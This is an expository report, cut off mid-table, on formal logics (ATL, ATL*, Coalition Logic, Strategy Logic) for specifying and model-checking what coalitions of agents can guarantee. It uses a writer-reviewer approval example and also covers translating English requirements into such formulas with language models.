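# Formal specifications of what coalitions of AI agents can guarantee

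## What it means for a group of agents to guarantee something

A coalition guarantee is a claim that a named group of agents in a system, the coalition, can make a property hold through its own choices, whatever the other agents do. An agent is anything in the system that makes choices, such as a program, robot, person or language model. Computer scientists write these claims as logical formulas, most often in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) or a related logic, and use software to check whether a formula holds in a mathematical model of the system.

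The subject grew out of program verification. In 1977 the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed using temporal logic, a logic of "always" and "eventually", to state what a continuously running program should do. By 1981 researchers had algorithms for checking such statements. This early work dealt with how a system as a whole could behave. In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (conference version 1997, journal version 2002), Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman divided the system into players and asked what each group of players could enforce.

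### Closed and open systems

Suppose someone submits a request to a pair of agents. "The request will go through" means that it goes through in every possible run of the system. "The request can go through" means that it goes through in at least one run, which may require every agent to cooperate. "The pair can get the request through, whatever anyone else does" is stronger than the second claim, because the pair must succeed without help, and weaker than the first, because the pair may have to choose its actions well.

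Whether the last claim has a separate meaning depends on the kind of system. In *Module checking*, Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper call a system closed if its own state completely determines its behaviour, and open if its behaviour depends on its interaction with an environment. A model of a closed system may still branch into several possible next states, but all the branches belong to the system. In an open system, some branches are the system's choices and others are the environment's, and the distinction matters a great deal.

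Ordinary temporal logics do not express what a group of agents can guarantee. Linear-time temporal logic (LTL) describes a single run, and a system satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do, so LTL covers only "this will happen". Computation tree logic (CTL) adds two quantifiers over runs, ∀ for "on every run from here" and ∃ for "on some run from here". CTL can therefore distinguish "after every problem an alarm will follow" from "after every problem an alarm remains possible", an example from Laroussinie's survey of temporal logics for games. But Laroussinie explains that "this component can ensure it" needs both kinds of quantification in one claim, namely that there is a way for the component to act such that the property holds whatever the others do.

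Alur and colleagues illustrate the gap with a multiprocessor machine called Gigamax. Its designers wanted to rule out deadlock, which here means a state from which some processor, say a, can never again get at a memory cell. The CTL version of the requirement was

∀G(∃F read ∧ ∃F write)

where G means "always" and F "eventually". From every state the system can reach, some run leads to a read and some run leads to a write. But those runs may need every other processor to step aside at the right moment, which is why the article calls this "collaborative possibility". The ATL version replaces the inner quantifiers:

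∀G(⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F write)

The ATL check requires processor a to have a way of acting that gets it access to the memory no matter what the other processors do, an "adversarial possibility". A machine in which another processor can hold the memory cell indefinitely, but can always release it, passes the CTL check and fails the ATL check.

In general, no CTL formula can express what a group of agents can guarantee, as two small games from the same article show. In both games, a process controls a left switch, which starts off and which the process may turn on permanently at any step. The environment sets a right switch at every step. In the first game, the environment must choose a position without knowing what the process is doing at that step. In the second, it can also choose to match whatever the left switch does. The two games have the same states, and each state has the same possible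 next states in both, so every LTL or CTL formula about the switches has the same truth value in both. The games differ only in what each agent can bring about, which a list of possible runs leaves out. Only in the second game can the environment keep the switches in the same position forever.

This also matters in practice, because engineers usually analyse a component before they know everything that will surround it. Alur and colleagues note that if component a satisfies ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F φ in an unconstrained environment, any larger system containing a satisfies it too. The CTL claim ∃F φ gives no such assurance, because the other components may prevent the run that reaches φ.

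### Game structures and a running example

To state these claims exactly one needs a model that keeps track of who chooses what. The standard one is the concurrent game structure. It consists of:

- a finite set of agents and a finite set of states;
- a set of propositions, with a record of which are true in each state;
- for each agent in each state, at least one available move;
- for each state and each combination of moves, one from every agent, the next state.

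In each state, all agents move at once, and their combined moves determine the next state. An agent with only one available move cannot affect which state comes next, so turn-taking is the special case in which at most one agent has more than one move in any state. A closed system is a narrower case, with only one agent. If the environment's behaviour matters, the modeller includes it as another agent.

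We will use an invented example throughout, with three agents: a writer w, a reviewer r and an outside agent x. The outside agent submits requests, some of them poisoned, and a request takes effect only if the writer and the reviewer both approve it.

| State | Moves | Next state | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait | x submits a clean or a poisoned request | clean or bad, respectively | 2 |
| clean | w and r each approve or hold, at the same time | done if both approve, otherwise wait | 4 |
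| bad | w and r each approve or hold, at the same time | breach if both approve, otherwise wait | 4 |
| done | no choices | done | 1 |
| breach | no choices | breach | 1 |

Each state carries a proposition with its own name, true there and nowhere else. Done and breach are final, which in a structure of this kind means that play stays there forever, since runs are infinite. (Some tools accept finite runs as well. The model checker that Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), in *ATL*AS*, describe handles both.)

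The structure has 2 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 12 transitions. The count is of combinations of moves. A drawing of the example needs only eight arrows, because three of the four combinations in clean lead back to the same place, and likewise in bad. In general, if agent a has dₐ(q) moves in state q, a structure with k agents has

m = Σ_q d₁(q) × d₂(q) × … × d_k(q)

transitions. This number m is the usual measure of how big a game structure is, and it climbs quickly with the number of agents who have a choice at the same time. Two agents with two moves each give four combinations in a state. Twenty such agents give 1,048,576.

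### Strategies, outcomes and the temporal operators

A strategy for an agent is a complete conditional plan. Alur and colleagues define it as a function that takes the whole sequence of states so far and returns a move available in the last of them, so the agent has perfect recall. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state, as in "approve in clean, hold in bad". Memory can matter when the goal is to visit two places, as in Laroussinie's example, because an agent may have to turn left at a junction the first time and right the second. Memoryless strategies are enough when the goal has one temporal operator and the agents see everything. A strategy for a coalition is one strategy for each member.

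The outcomes of a coalition's strategies are the runs that remain possible once those strategies are fixed. Formally, a run q₀, q₁, q₂, … is an outcome if, at every step, some combination of moves leads from the current state to the next and includes the moves that the members' strategies prescribe. Agents outside the coalition can make any moves, and need not follow a strategy or choose consistently from one step to the next.

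In the example, if w adopts the plan "always hold", every outcome goes from wait to clean or bad and back to wait, forever. If w instead holds only in bad, some outcomes end in done, because r may approve a clean request at the same moment as w.

The logics use four temporal operators to describe what happens along a run. The successive states of a run λ are λ[0], λ[1], λ[2], ….

| Symbol | In words | The run λ satisfies it if | In the example |
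|---|---|---|---|
| X φ | in the next state, φ | φ holds at λ[1] | X bad: the next request is poisoned (from wait) |
| G φ | always φ | φ holds at λ[i] for every i ≥ 0 | G ¬breach: no breach ever happens |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ holds at λ[i] for some i ≥ 0 | F done: a clean request eventually takes effect |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ holds at some λ[i], and φ at every λ[j] with 0 ≤ j < i | (¬bad) U done: this happens before any poisoned request arrives |

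Two of these are shorthand. F φ is the same as "true U φ", and G φ is the same as ¬F ¬φ. F sets no deadline, so a run satisfies F done whether done becomes true after two steps or ten million.

The coalition formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true in a state if the members of A have strategies such that every outcome from that state satisfies φ. The CTL quantifiers cover only the two extreme cases. If A contains every agent, a choice of strategies leaves a single run, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ amounts to ∃. If A is empty, no strategies are fixed and every run is an outcome, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ amounts to ∀.

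Alur and colleagues also describe the definition as a contest between two players. In each round, a protagonist picks moves for the members of A, and then an antagonist, who knows those moves, picks moves for all the other agents. The outsiders can therefore coordinate and always respond to what the coalition has chosen. Jamroga and Penczek, in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, call the resulting logics "very weak" by the standards of game theory because they amount to a worst-case analysis in which the coalition either surely wins or doesn't. That criticism is fair if one wants to predict how reasonable agents will behave, but it matters much less if the outsider is an attacker whose aims nobody knows.

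A true formula establishes only that suitable strategies exist, which is less than the word "guarantee" may suggest. The coalition's members may not follow those strategies, and showing that they will can be harder than showing that the strategies exist when nobody has fixed the agents' behaviour in advance.

### What the coalitions in the example can do

Start in wait. Three facts about the example will be needed again.

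**The writer alone can prevent breach forever, so ⟨⟨w⟩⟩G ¬breach is true.** The only way into breach is a joint approval in bad, which never occurs if w always holds there, whatever r and x do. By symmetry, r has the same power. Both plans mentioned above establish the formula. Always holding also blocks every legitimate request, while holding only in bad leaves done reachable, but the formula doesn't distinguish the two plans.

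**The writer and the reviewer together cannot guarantee done, so ⟨⟨w, r⟩⟩F done is false.** Play enters done only from clean, and it enters clean only if x submits a clean request. If x always submits poisoned requests, play never reaches clean, whatever w and r do. A strategy guarantees done only if every possible outcome reaches done, and every strategy available to w and r has an outcome that doesn't.

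All three agents together can reach done, so ⟨⟨w, r, x⟩⟩F done is true. The outside agent x submits a clean request, w and r approve it, and the run reaches done in two steps. This is the collaborative possibility ∃F done. Checking only that formula would show that requests can be completed, but not that completion depends entirely on x's cooperation.

Agents in these models can often prevent something but cannot bring much about. Jamroga and Penczek describe two robots that push a carriage from opposite sides around a circular track with three positions. If both push, or neither does, the carriage stays put; if one pushes alone, the carriage moves one position in that robot's direction. Neither robot can guarantee that the carriage will ever reach a different position. However, if the carriage starts at position 0, the first robot can keep it out of position 1 forever by waiting when the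 carriage is at position 0 and pushing when it is at position 2.

When a coalition lacks a guarantee, the outsiders do not always have the opposite one. They do in the example, where w and r cannot force done and x alone can prevent it. But in rock-paper-scissors, which Laroussinie models as a concurrent game structure, the first player has no strategy that ensures a win in the next step, and the second player has no strategy that ensures the first player won't win, because any fixed choice by either side can be defeated by some reply from the other. Alur and colleagues point out that the outsiders do always have the opposite guarantee if agents take turns, so the exceptions arise from simultaneous moves. A false ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ therefore means only that no strategy of A ensures φ against everything the outsiders might do, not that the outsiders have a strategy that prevents φ whatever A does.

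### Model checking and its cost

One can check the three facts above by looking at the table, but a model with millions of states requires an algorithm. Model checking is the task of deciding by algorithm whether a given model satisfies a given formula. Unlike testing, which tries only some runs, it accounts for all of them, including runs that never end. This is feasible because the number of states is finite. For coalition formulas, the basic step is to find the states from which the coalition can force the next state into a given set. The result applies only to the model. If a real reviewer could also edit the request before approving it, and the model has no such move, the result does not extend to that reviewer.

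The difficulty of model checking depends on the logic and on what the agents can see, and this report refers often to four levels. A problem is polynomial if the running time grows at most like a fixed power of the input size n, such as n². It is exponential if the time grows like 2ⁿ, and doubly exponential if it grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. At n = 5 these are 25, 32 and about 4.3 billion; at n = 10 they are 100, 1,024 and a number with 309 digits. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance correctly, however long it runs, although particular instances may still be easy. Alur and colleagues give an example of each level. Checking ATL is polynomial, taking time proportional to the number of transitions m times the length of the formula. If single agents must act on a partial view of the state, the problem becomes exponential. For ATL*, which extends ATL by allowing arbitrary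 temporal formulas after the coalition, the time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but polynomial in the size of the structure when that length is bounded. For coalitions whose members have partial views and remember everything they have seen, the problem is undecidable. (Between polynomial and exponential there are intermediate classes, including NP and PSPACE, whose hardest problems have no known polynomial algorithm.) Some problems are harder than doubly exponential but still decidable. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli list Strategy Logic, which refers to strategies explicitly, as non-elementary, meaning that no fixed stack of exponentials bounds the time.

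The polynomial bound for ATL assumes that the input is a structure written out in full, state by state and transition by transition. Engineers hardly ever write one out. They describe a system by its variables, and thirty yes-or-no variables allow 2³⁰ states, a little over a billion. In *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026) stress that complexity results for fully listed structures can substantially understate the difficulty a practical tool faces, because the tool receives the short description. They cite earlier work on a compact modelling language showing that the polynomial problem for ATL with agents who see everything becomes exponential when measured against the length of the description.

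## Writing the specification

Each formula so far has put one coalition in front of one temporal operator. Many requirements do not fit that form, and logicians have designed several much broader languages as well as a narrower one, Coalition Logic. Coalition Logic is a good place to start because its rules carry over to ATL.

### Coalition Logic and the rules of joint ability

Coalition Logic covers a single round of moves. Pauly (1999), in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, built it on a notion from social choice theory: a coalition is effective for a set of states if it can guarantee that the next state will be in that set. The logic adds one operator for each coalition to propositional logic, often written [A]φ. This means the same as ATL's ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ, and we will use the ATL notation.

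In the state bad of the running example, the writer is effective for {wait} by holding. It is effective only for {wait, breach} by approving, because the reviewer's move then decides between the two. The writer and the reviewer together are effective for {wait} and also for {breach}.

A handful of principles governs this kind of ability. Pauly, in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, proved that they are complete, so that every formula true in all models follows from them. In the version that Jamroga (2015), in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, gives, they are, besides the laws of propositional logic:

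- All the agents together can always bring about something, and no coalition can bring about a contradiction.
- If φ is not already certain to hold in the next state, all the agents together can make it false there: ¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩Xφ → ⟨⟨all⟩⟩X¬φ.
- Monotonicity: if φ implies ψ, a coalition that can bring about φ can bring about ψ.
- Superadditivity: if A and B have no members in common, then ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ ∧ ⟨⟨B⟩⟩Xψ → ⟨⟨A ∪ B⟩⟩X(φ ∧ ψ).

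Superadditivity holds because A has moves that secure φ whatever B does, and B has moves that secure ψ whatever A does. If both coalitions make those moves, they secure both φ and ψ. The coalitions must not overlap, since an agent cannot make two moves at once. For example, from the state wait, agent x can force either clean or bad, but not both.

The principle sets only a minimum on what a coalition can guarantee. Jamroga notes that neither of the carriage-pushing robots can keep the carriage in place for one step on its own, but the two can do so together by both waiting.

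Superadditivity also depends on the assumption that separate coalitions can always combine their joint moves. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) identifies this as one of three assumptions behind the standard account. The other two are that every coalition always has a joint move available and that the moves of all agents together lead to exactly one next state. The paper constructs a logic without any of the three. The assumption about combining moves is the most likely to cause trouble in practice. If two agents share a tool that only one of them can use at a time, "a can use it now" and "b can use it now" may both seem true, yet they can't both use it. In a standard game structure, the modeller has to let both agents try to use the tool, and specify in the transition table what happens when they clash.

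### ATL and ATL*

One can nest Coalition Logic formulas to look any fixed number of steps ahead. In wait, ⟨⟨x⟩⟩X⟨⟨w, r⟩⟩X breach is true: x can submit a poisoned request, after which w and r can approve it. But no finite nesting expresses "never" or "eventually". ATL adds these. Its formulas are the ones that the following grammar generates, where the bar means "or" and p is any proposition:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U φ)

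Propositions, ¬ and ∧ have their usual meanings, and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ still means that A has strategies under which every outcome satisfies what follows. The long-term operators build on the one-step operator in a regular way. For example,

⟨⟨r⟩⟩G ¬breach ↔ ¬breach ∧ ⟨⟨r⟩⟩X ⟨⟨r⟩⟩G ¬breach

The reviewer can prevent a breach forever if and only if there is no breach now and the reviewer can ensure a next state from which it can still do so. Model-checking algorithms for ATL use this equivalence.

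In ATL every temporal operator has its own coalition directly in front of it. ATL* lifts the restriction by separating formulas about states (φ) from formulas about runs (γ):

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ

γ ::= φ | ¬γ | γ ∧ γ | Xγ | γ U γ

A run satisfies a state formula if its first state does. The temporal operators mean what they did before, except that they now apply to the rest of the run from a given point, rather than to a single state, so one can nest them. For example, GFγ means that γ holds infinitely often, and FGγ means that γ always holds from some point on.

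Alur and colleagues use this to state a requirement that ATL cannot express:

⟨⟨a⟩⟩(FG ¬req ∨ GF grant)

Agent a has a strategy that ensures requests eventually stop or grants happen infinitely often. The proof considers a model with one agent, where the formula reduces to the claim that a certain kind of run exists. CTL is known to be unable to express this claim.

Even for "infinitely many grants" alone, the obvious ATL formula, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩F grant, is too weak. Suppose a has a single grant to give and can delay it indefinitely. If a does nothing, then at every moment it can still make a grant, so the formula is true even though a can never make more than one.

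ATL* is also useful when a coalition must achieve several things with the same strategy. The formula ⟨⟨w⟩⟩G ¬breach did not distinguish a writer that rejects everything from one that rejects only poisoned requests. The following formula does rule out rejecting everything:

⟨⟨w, r⟩⟩(G ¬breach ∧ (F clean → F done))

The writer and the reviewer can prevent breach and, if a clean request arrives, complete one. The formula is true in the state wait because both agents can follow the plan "approve in clean, hold in bad". If both agents always hold, a run with a clean request violates the completion requirement. Two separate ATL formulas, one for safety and one for completing clean requests, would not establish that a single plan achieves both.

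Some ATL* formulas can also be written in ATL, but less conveniently. For example, Jamroga uses the ATL* formula ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩(F pos₀ ∧ F pos₁ ∧ F pos₂) to state that two robots can visit all three positions of their track. He translates it into ATL by spelling out every order in which they might visit the positions. The ATL version is far longer, and it is equivalent only if the robots can remember where they have been.

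### What a coalition cannot avoid

Each coalition quantifier has a dual, written ⟦A⟧ with doubled square brackets:

⟦A⟧φ means ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩¬φ

⟦A⟧φ means that A cannot avoid φ, that is, A has no strategies that make φ false in every outcome. So ⟦A⟧G φ is the same as ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩F ¬φ, and ⟦A⟧F φ is the same as ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩G ¬φ.

If A can enforce φ, the outsiders cannot avoid it. The converse can fail, as in rock-paper-scissors, and Alur and colleagues give a more compact example. In a state q, players 1 and 2 each have two moves, and the four combinations lead to four different states. The proposition p is true in two of them:

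| | Player 2 makes move 1 | Player 2 makes move 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 makes move 1 | p | not p |
| Player 1 makes move 2 | not p | p |

Player 1 wants the two players' moves to match, which is the proposition p. Player 1 cannot guarantee this, because player 2 may pick the other move, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X p is false. Player 2 has no move that is sure to differ from player 1's, so it cannot guarantee avoiding p, and ⟦2⟧X p is true.

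The gap disappears if the players take turns, because no one has to choose a move while another player is secretly choosing. If player 1 moves first, player 2 can see the move and choose a different one to avoid p. If player 2 moves first, player 1 can copy the move and enforce p. More generally, when a member of A chooses the next state, A can enforce p there if any successor satisfies p; if none does, the outsiders avoid p without doing anything. When an outsider chooses, A can enforce p only if every successor satisfies it, since otherwise the outsider can pick one that doesn't. In both cases, either A can enforce p or the outsiders can avoid it, but not both. The same holds for goals that extend over infinite runs by a theorem called determinacy, which Alur and colleagues take from earlier work on infinite games. In turn-based structures, "A can enforce φ" and "the outsiders cannot avoid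 φ" are therefore equivalent.

The introduction to the article by Alur and colleagues explains ⟦a⟧G φ as "all the others can enforce G φ", but that reading is safe only when agents take turns. If agents move simultaneously and the others must have an actual strategy, the specification should use ⟨⟨all but a⟩⟩G φ.

### The railway gate

Alur and colleagues also describe a protocol for a train at a railway crossing, and their five requirements for it are still good models. Outside the gate, the train may stay where it is or request entry. The controller may grant the request, deny it or delay. A train with a grant may enter or give up the grant. Once the train is inside, the controller may keep the gate closed or reopen it to new requests, which in this model puts the train outside again. Each requirement is written as a formula that begins with ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G, which means "in every state that can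 arise".

| Formula | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G((out ∧ ¬grant) → ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩G out) | Whenever the train is outside without a grant, the controller can keep it out forever. |
| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(out → ⟦ctr⟧G out) | Whenever the train is outside, the controller cannot force it in. |
| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(out → ⟨⟨ctr, train⟩⟩F in) | Whenever the train is outside, the two together can get it in. |
| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(out → ⟨⟨train⟩⟩F(request ∧ ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩F grant ∧ ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩G ¬grant)) | Whenever the train is outside, it can get to make a request, and the controller can then grant it or refuse forever. |
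| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(in → ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩X out) | Whenever the train is inside, the controller can have it out in the next step. |

Each formula specifies a situation, an agent or group, and what that agent or group can or cannot do there. The conditions are exact. For example, deleting "without a grant" from the requirement about keeping the train out would make the formula false, because a train that already has a grant may enter at once.

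The specification both establishes and limits the controller's power. A CTL formula could require that whenever the train is outside without a grant, some run keeps it outside forever. A design would satisfy this formula whether the train alone decides, the controller alone decides, or both must cooperate to keep the train outside. The ATL requirements instead give the controller a veto and leave the train free to stay out. The requirement about requests also nests one agent's power inside another's, so that the train can bring about a situation in which the controller decides.

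The requirement that the controller and the train can together get the train in is equivalent to the CTL formula ∃F in only because the model has no other agents. If a signal operator could also block the line, ⟨⟨ctr, train⟩⟩F in would require the controller and the train to succeed whatever the operator did, while ∃F in would allow the operator to help.

### Three kinds of safety requirement

When a specification distinguishes between agents, "the system is safe" can mean different things. Suppose we trust the reviewer in the running example but think the writer and the outside agent may be working together.

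| Requirement | Formula | In wait |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers can prevent harm | ⟨⟨r⟩⟩G ¬breach | true |
| Suspects cannot force harm | ¬⟨⟨w, x⟩⟩F breach | true |
| Harm never occurs | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬breach | false |

The reviewer r can prevent breach by holding in state bad, so w and x cannot force it. Breach is still possible through the run wait, bad, breach, in which x submits a poisoned request and both w and r approve it. A system can therefore cause harm even if it passes the check that suspects cannot force harm.

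Checking more coalitions doesn't help much. Alur and colleagues note that if a property always holds in a system, then no component can violate it alone, but that the property can fail even when no component can violate it alone. In the example, even pairs of agents cannot force breach. The pairs {w, x} and {r, x} fail if the remaining agent holds, and {w, r} fails if x submits only clean requests. Of the eight coalitions, including the empty one, only the coalition of all three agents can force breach.

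If harm never occurs, then any controllers can trivially prevent it. If the controllers can prevent it, then no group of suspects that excludes them can force it. Neither implication can be reversed. In the running example, the harm is preventable but may still occur. In the matching game, let p mean "safe", player 1 be the controller and player 2 the suspect. Player 2 can't force harm, but player 1 can't prevent it either.

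It is therefore easy to write a weaker requirement than one intends. Jamroga expresses voter privacy as ¬⟨⟨system⟩⟩F revealed, where revealed (a disjunction over the candidates) means that the system has disclosed how a particular voter voted. A voting system that publishes a ballot whenever the voter presses the wrong button satisfies this formula, because a careful voter never presses it and so the system has no strategy that is certain to reveal the vote. If the designer wants to count that leak as a failure, the formula should be ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬revealed.

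However, "harm never occurs" is often too strong a requirement for a model in which agents can make mistakes. In the running example, the only ways to make it true are to change the transitions or remove moves, such as the reviewer's option to approve a poisoned request. It is then more useful to check "controllers can prevent harm", because if that holds, removing the controllers' bad moves would be enough to rule harm out.

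### Small coalitions for guarantees, large ones for threats

A coalition never loses abilities by gaining members. For a single step, this follows from superadditivity. If ψ is "true", which any coalition B can bring about, then ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ implies ⟨⟨A ∪ B⟩⟩Xφ. The same holds for whole strategies, because if the original members keep theirs, every run that can result was already possible under those strategies, whatever the new members do.

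A guarantee is therefore most informative when stated for the smallest coalition that has it. If r alone can prevent breach, then so can {w, r}, {r, x} and all three agents together. Checking only {w, r} would not tell us whether the reviewer needs the writer's help, which anyone who distrusts the writer needs to know. There may be several smallest coalitions. In the example, w, r and x can each prevent breach alone, but x can do so only by submitting nothing but clean requests, which doesn't help anyone worried about x.

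For threats, a specifier should instead put into the suspected coalition everyone whose good behaviour the safety case does not rely on. If {w, x} cannot force breach, then neither w nor x can force it alone. But showing that x cannot force breach alone does not rule out collusion. Suppose the rules changed so that the writer's approval was enough for a request to take effect. Then x still couldn't force breach alone, because the writer might hold, but x and w together could force it in two steps.

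If we suspect all three agents, "suspects cannot force harm" becomes ¬⟨⟨w, r, x⟩⟩F breach. Together, the three agents can force a breach exactly if some run leads to one, so this formula is equivalent to ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬breach, "harm never occurs". Each agent the specifier stops suspecting makes the requirement easier to satisfy but means trusting one more agent.

### Strategies that agents can abandon

Nested coalition quantifiers in ATL have a consequence that surprises many readers. Consider

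⟨⟨w⟩⟩G(¬done ∧ ⟨⟨w, r, x⟩⟩F done)

In the state wait, the writer can ensure that no request ever goes through, even though at every moment all three agents together can still get one through. The writer's strategy is to hold forever, so play never reaches done. Both claims hold because the inner quantifier lets every agent choose a new strategy, including the writer, which could drop its plan and approve a clean request.

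Jamroga remarks that this treatment agrees with CTL, where a run chosen by an outer quantifier does not restrict an inner one, but arguably not with game theory, where a strategy is a complete plan for everything an agent will do. Researchers have proposed two main repairs. ATL with irrevocable strategies deletes all the writer's other moves from the model once the writer chooses a strategy, and then evaluates the rest of the formula. The formula above is then false, because a writer that must keep holding can never help to reach done. ATL with strategy contexts keeps a record of the strategies in force. An inner quantifier replaces the strategies of the agents it names and leaves everyone else's in place.

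Laroussinie gives a case where this matters. A server must have one strategy under which each of several clients, acting on its own, can get its requests granted. Three attempts in ATL or ATL* fail:

- ⟨⟨server⟩⟩G(req₁ → ⟨⟨client₁⟩⟩F grant₁), and likewise for the other clients, discards the server's strategy at the inner quantifier. Each client would have to force a grant from an uncooperative server.
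- Putting the server into the inner coalition as well, ⟨⟨server, client₁⟩⟩F grant₁, lets the server choose a different strategy for each client.
- Putting the server and all the clients into a single outer coalition assumes that the clients cooperate with one another.

With strategy contexts the server's choice stays fixed while each client looks for its own response.

Sometimes the specifier already has a particular strategy in mind. Van der Hoek and colleagues designed Counterfactual ATL for this, with formulas of the form "if agent a committed to strategy σ, φ would hold". With σ as the reviewer's plan of holding in bad, one can state that if the reviewer follows σ, breach never occurs. ⟨⟨r⟩⟩G ¬breach only establishes that some such plan exists, whereas this formula specifies the plan, so an engineer could compare it with what a real reviewer does. Unlike all of these logics, STIT logic,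 named after the phrase "seeing to it that", describes what an agent actually brings about through its choice, rather than what it could bring about.

### Strategy Logic

Strategy Logic lets a formula name and reuse strategies. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman introduced it for two-player, turn-based games. In their logic, "player 1 can enforce ψ" is written ∃s ∀t ψ(s, t), which means that player 1 has a strategy s such that, for every strategy t of player 2, the resulting run satisfies ψ. *Reasoning About Strategies* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2011) extended the logic to any number of agents moving at once. It also allowed agents to share a strategy, and allowed one agent to change strategy during a run without making the others change theirs, neither of which was possible in the original.

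Their language consists of LTL plus three constructions, here with ∃ and ∀ in place of their brackets:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | Xφ | φ U φ | ∃s φ | ∀s φ | (a, s)φ

∃s φ means that φ is true for some strategy s, and ∀s φ that it is true for every strategy s. The binding (a, s)φ means that φ is true when agent a follows s. Once every agent has a strategy, only one run remains, and the temporal operators describe that run. In this notation ⟨⟨w, r⟩⟩G ¬breach becomes

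∃s ∃t ∀u (w, s)(r, t)(x, u) G ¬breach

ATL lets agents outside the coalition act freely, while this formula has x follow a strategy u. The difference doesn't matter here, because for any moves x might make along a run, some strategy prescribes those moves.

Small changes to the formula change what it requires. Binding w and r to the same variable, as in ∃s ∀u (w, s)(r, s)(x, u) G ¬breach, requires them to succeed with the same strategy. Moving ∃t to the right of ∀u in the original formula makes the requirement much weaker, because the reviewer's strategy can then depend on the one x has chosen. A binding inside a temporal operator changes one agent's strategy partway through the run without changing the others'.

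Commitment needs no special treatment, since a strategy stays in force until a new binding replaces it. For a server S with two clients a and b, Laroussinie's requirement can take this form:

∃s [ ∃t ∀u (S, s)(a, t)(b, u) G(reqₐ → F grantₐ) ∧ ∃t ∀u (S, s)(b, t)(a, u) G(req_b → F grant_b) ]

The same s appears in both halves, so the server needs one strategy that works for both clients. Each client has its own t, which must work whatever the other client does.

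The same device expresses Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies from which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Give each agent a goal, γ_w, γ_r and γ_x. An equilibrium exists if

∃s ∃t ∃u [ (∃v (w, v)(r, t)(x, u)γ_w → (w, s)(r, t)(x, u)γ_w)
∧ (∃v (w, s)(r, v)(x, u)γ_r → (w, s)(r, t)(x, u)γ_r)
∧ (∃v (w, s)(r, t)(x, v)γ_x → (w, s)(r, t)(x, u)γ_x) ]

The first line means that if the writer could achieve its goal by switching from s to some other strategy v, while the reviewer and x stick to t and u, then the writer already achieves it with s. The other lines state the same condition for the reviewer and for x. Suppose the writer and the reviewer want F done and x wants F breach. In one equilibrium, both controllers approve only clean requests and x submits a clean one. The controllers get what they want, and x would gain nothing by sending a poisoned request, because the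 controllers would hold it.

The formula must keep s, t and u fixed while comparing four different ways of playing, which ordinary ATL* quantifiers cannot do. Later work uses equilibria to limit what outsiders may plausibly do, but the freedom to compare runs means that formulas take much more computation to check. Mogavero and colleagues found a fragment that contains ATL* and takes no more computation to check than ATL* does. In this fragment, each choice of strategies serves a single goal. Neither the server requirement nor the equilibrium formula has that form.

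## Turning a requirement in ordinary language into a formula

Most requirements start as sentences, and someone has to turn each sentence into a formula before software can check it. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse et al., 2026) describes writing formulas and scale as the two main bottlenecks in applying formal methods. Language models can now do much of the translation for logics such as LTL. Coalition formulas are harder because the translator also has to work out which agents need an ability and whose help they may rely on, and the English sentence often doesn't specify either.

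### What "every rover can" means

Take the sentence "every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area", and suppose there are three rovers. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, give two formulas for it. On the distributive reading, each rover has the ability on its own:

⟨⟨Rover₁⟩⟩G ¬in_hazardous_area₁ ∧ ⟨⟨Rover₂⟩⟩G ¬in_hazardous_area₂ ∧ ⟨⟨Rover₃⟩⟩G ¬in_hazardous_area₃

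On the collective reading, the rovers have it as a coalition:

⟨⟨Rover₁, Rover₂, Rover₃⟩⟩G ¬in_hazardous_area

Let the last proposition mean that at least one rover is in a hazardous area. The distributive reading then implies the collective one, because if each rover follows its own safe strategy, all three stay out. The collective reading doesn't imply the distributive one, because one rover might be able to push another into a crater. The three could still stay out together by not pushing, but the rover at risk couldn't guarantee its safety alone. If one rover might malfunction, the specifier almost certainly wants the distributive formula.

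The same thing can happen in the running example, where "Every agent can prevent a breach" is true on both readings. In the variant from the previous section, where the writer's approval is enough, the reviewer can't prevent a breach. The distributive reading is therefore false, but the collective reading, ⟨⟨w, r, x⟩⟩G ¬breach, is still true. If a translator produced this formula, it would account for every word in the sentence, but the check would pass a system with a powerless reviewer.

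The phrase "a hazardous area" is ambiguous too. Aruta and colleagues point out that it can be read grammatically to mean that, for each rover, there is some hazardous area it can guarantee never to enter. A rover that can avoid one crater but not another would satisfy this reading. Neither formula above expresses it, and few people writing a safety requirement would intend it.

### A dataset of sentences and coalition formulas

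Aruta and colleagues built what they believe is the first dataset for translating English into ATL and ATL*. Two experts wrote 1,100 sentences by hand, with one or more formulas for each, and three annotators reviewed them. Besides plain sentences, the dataset covers five families of ambiguity in roughly equal shares. The examples here are shortened from those in the article.

| Family | Sentence | Formula |
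|---|---|---|
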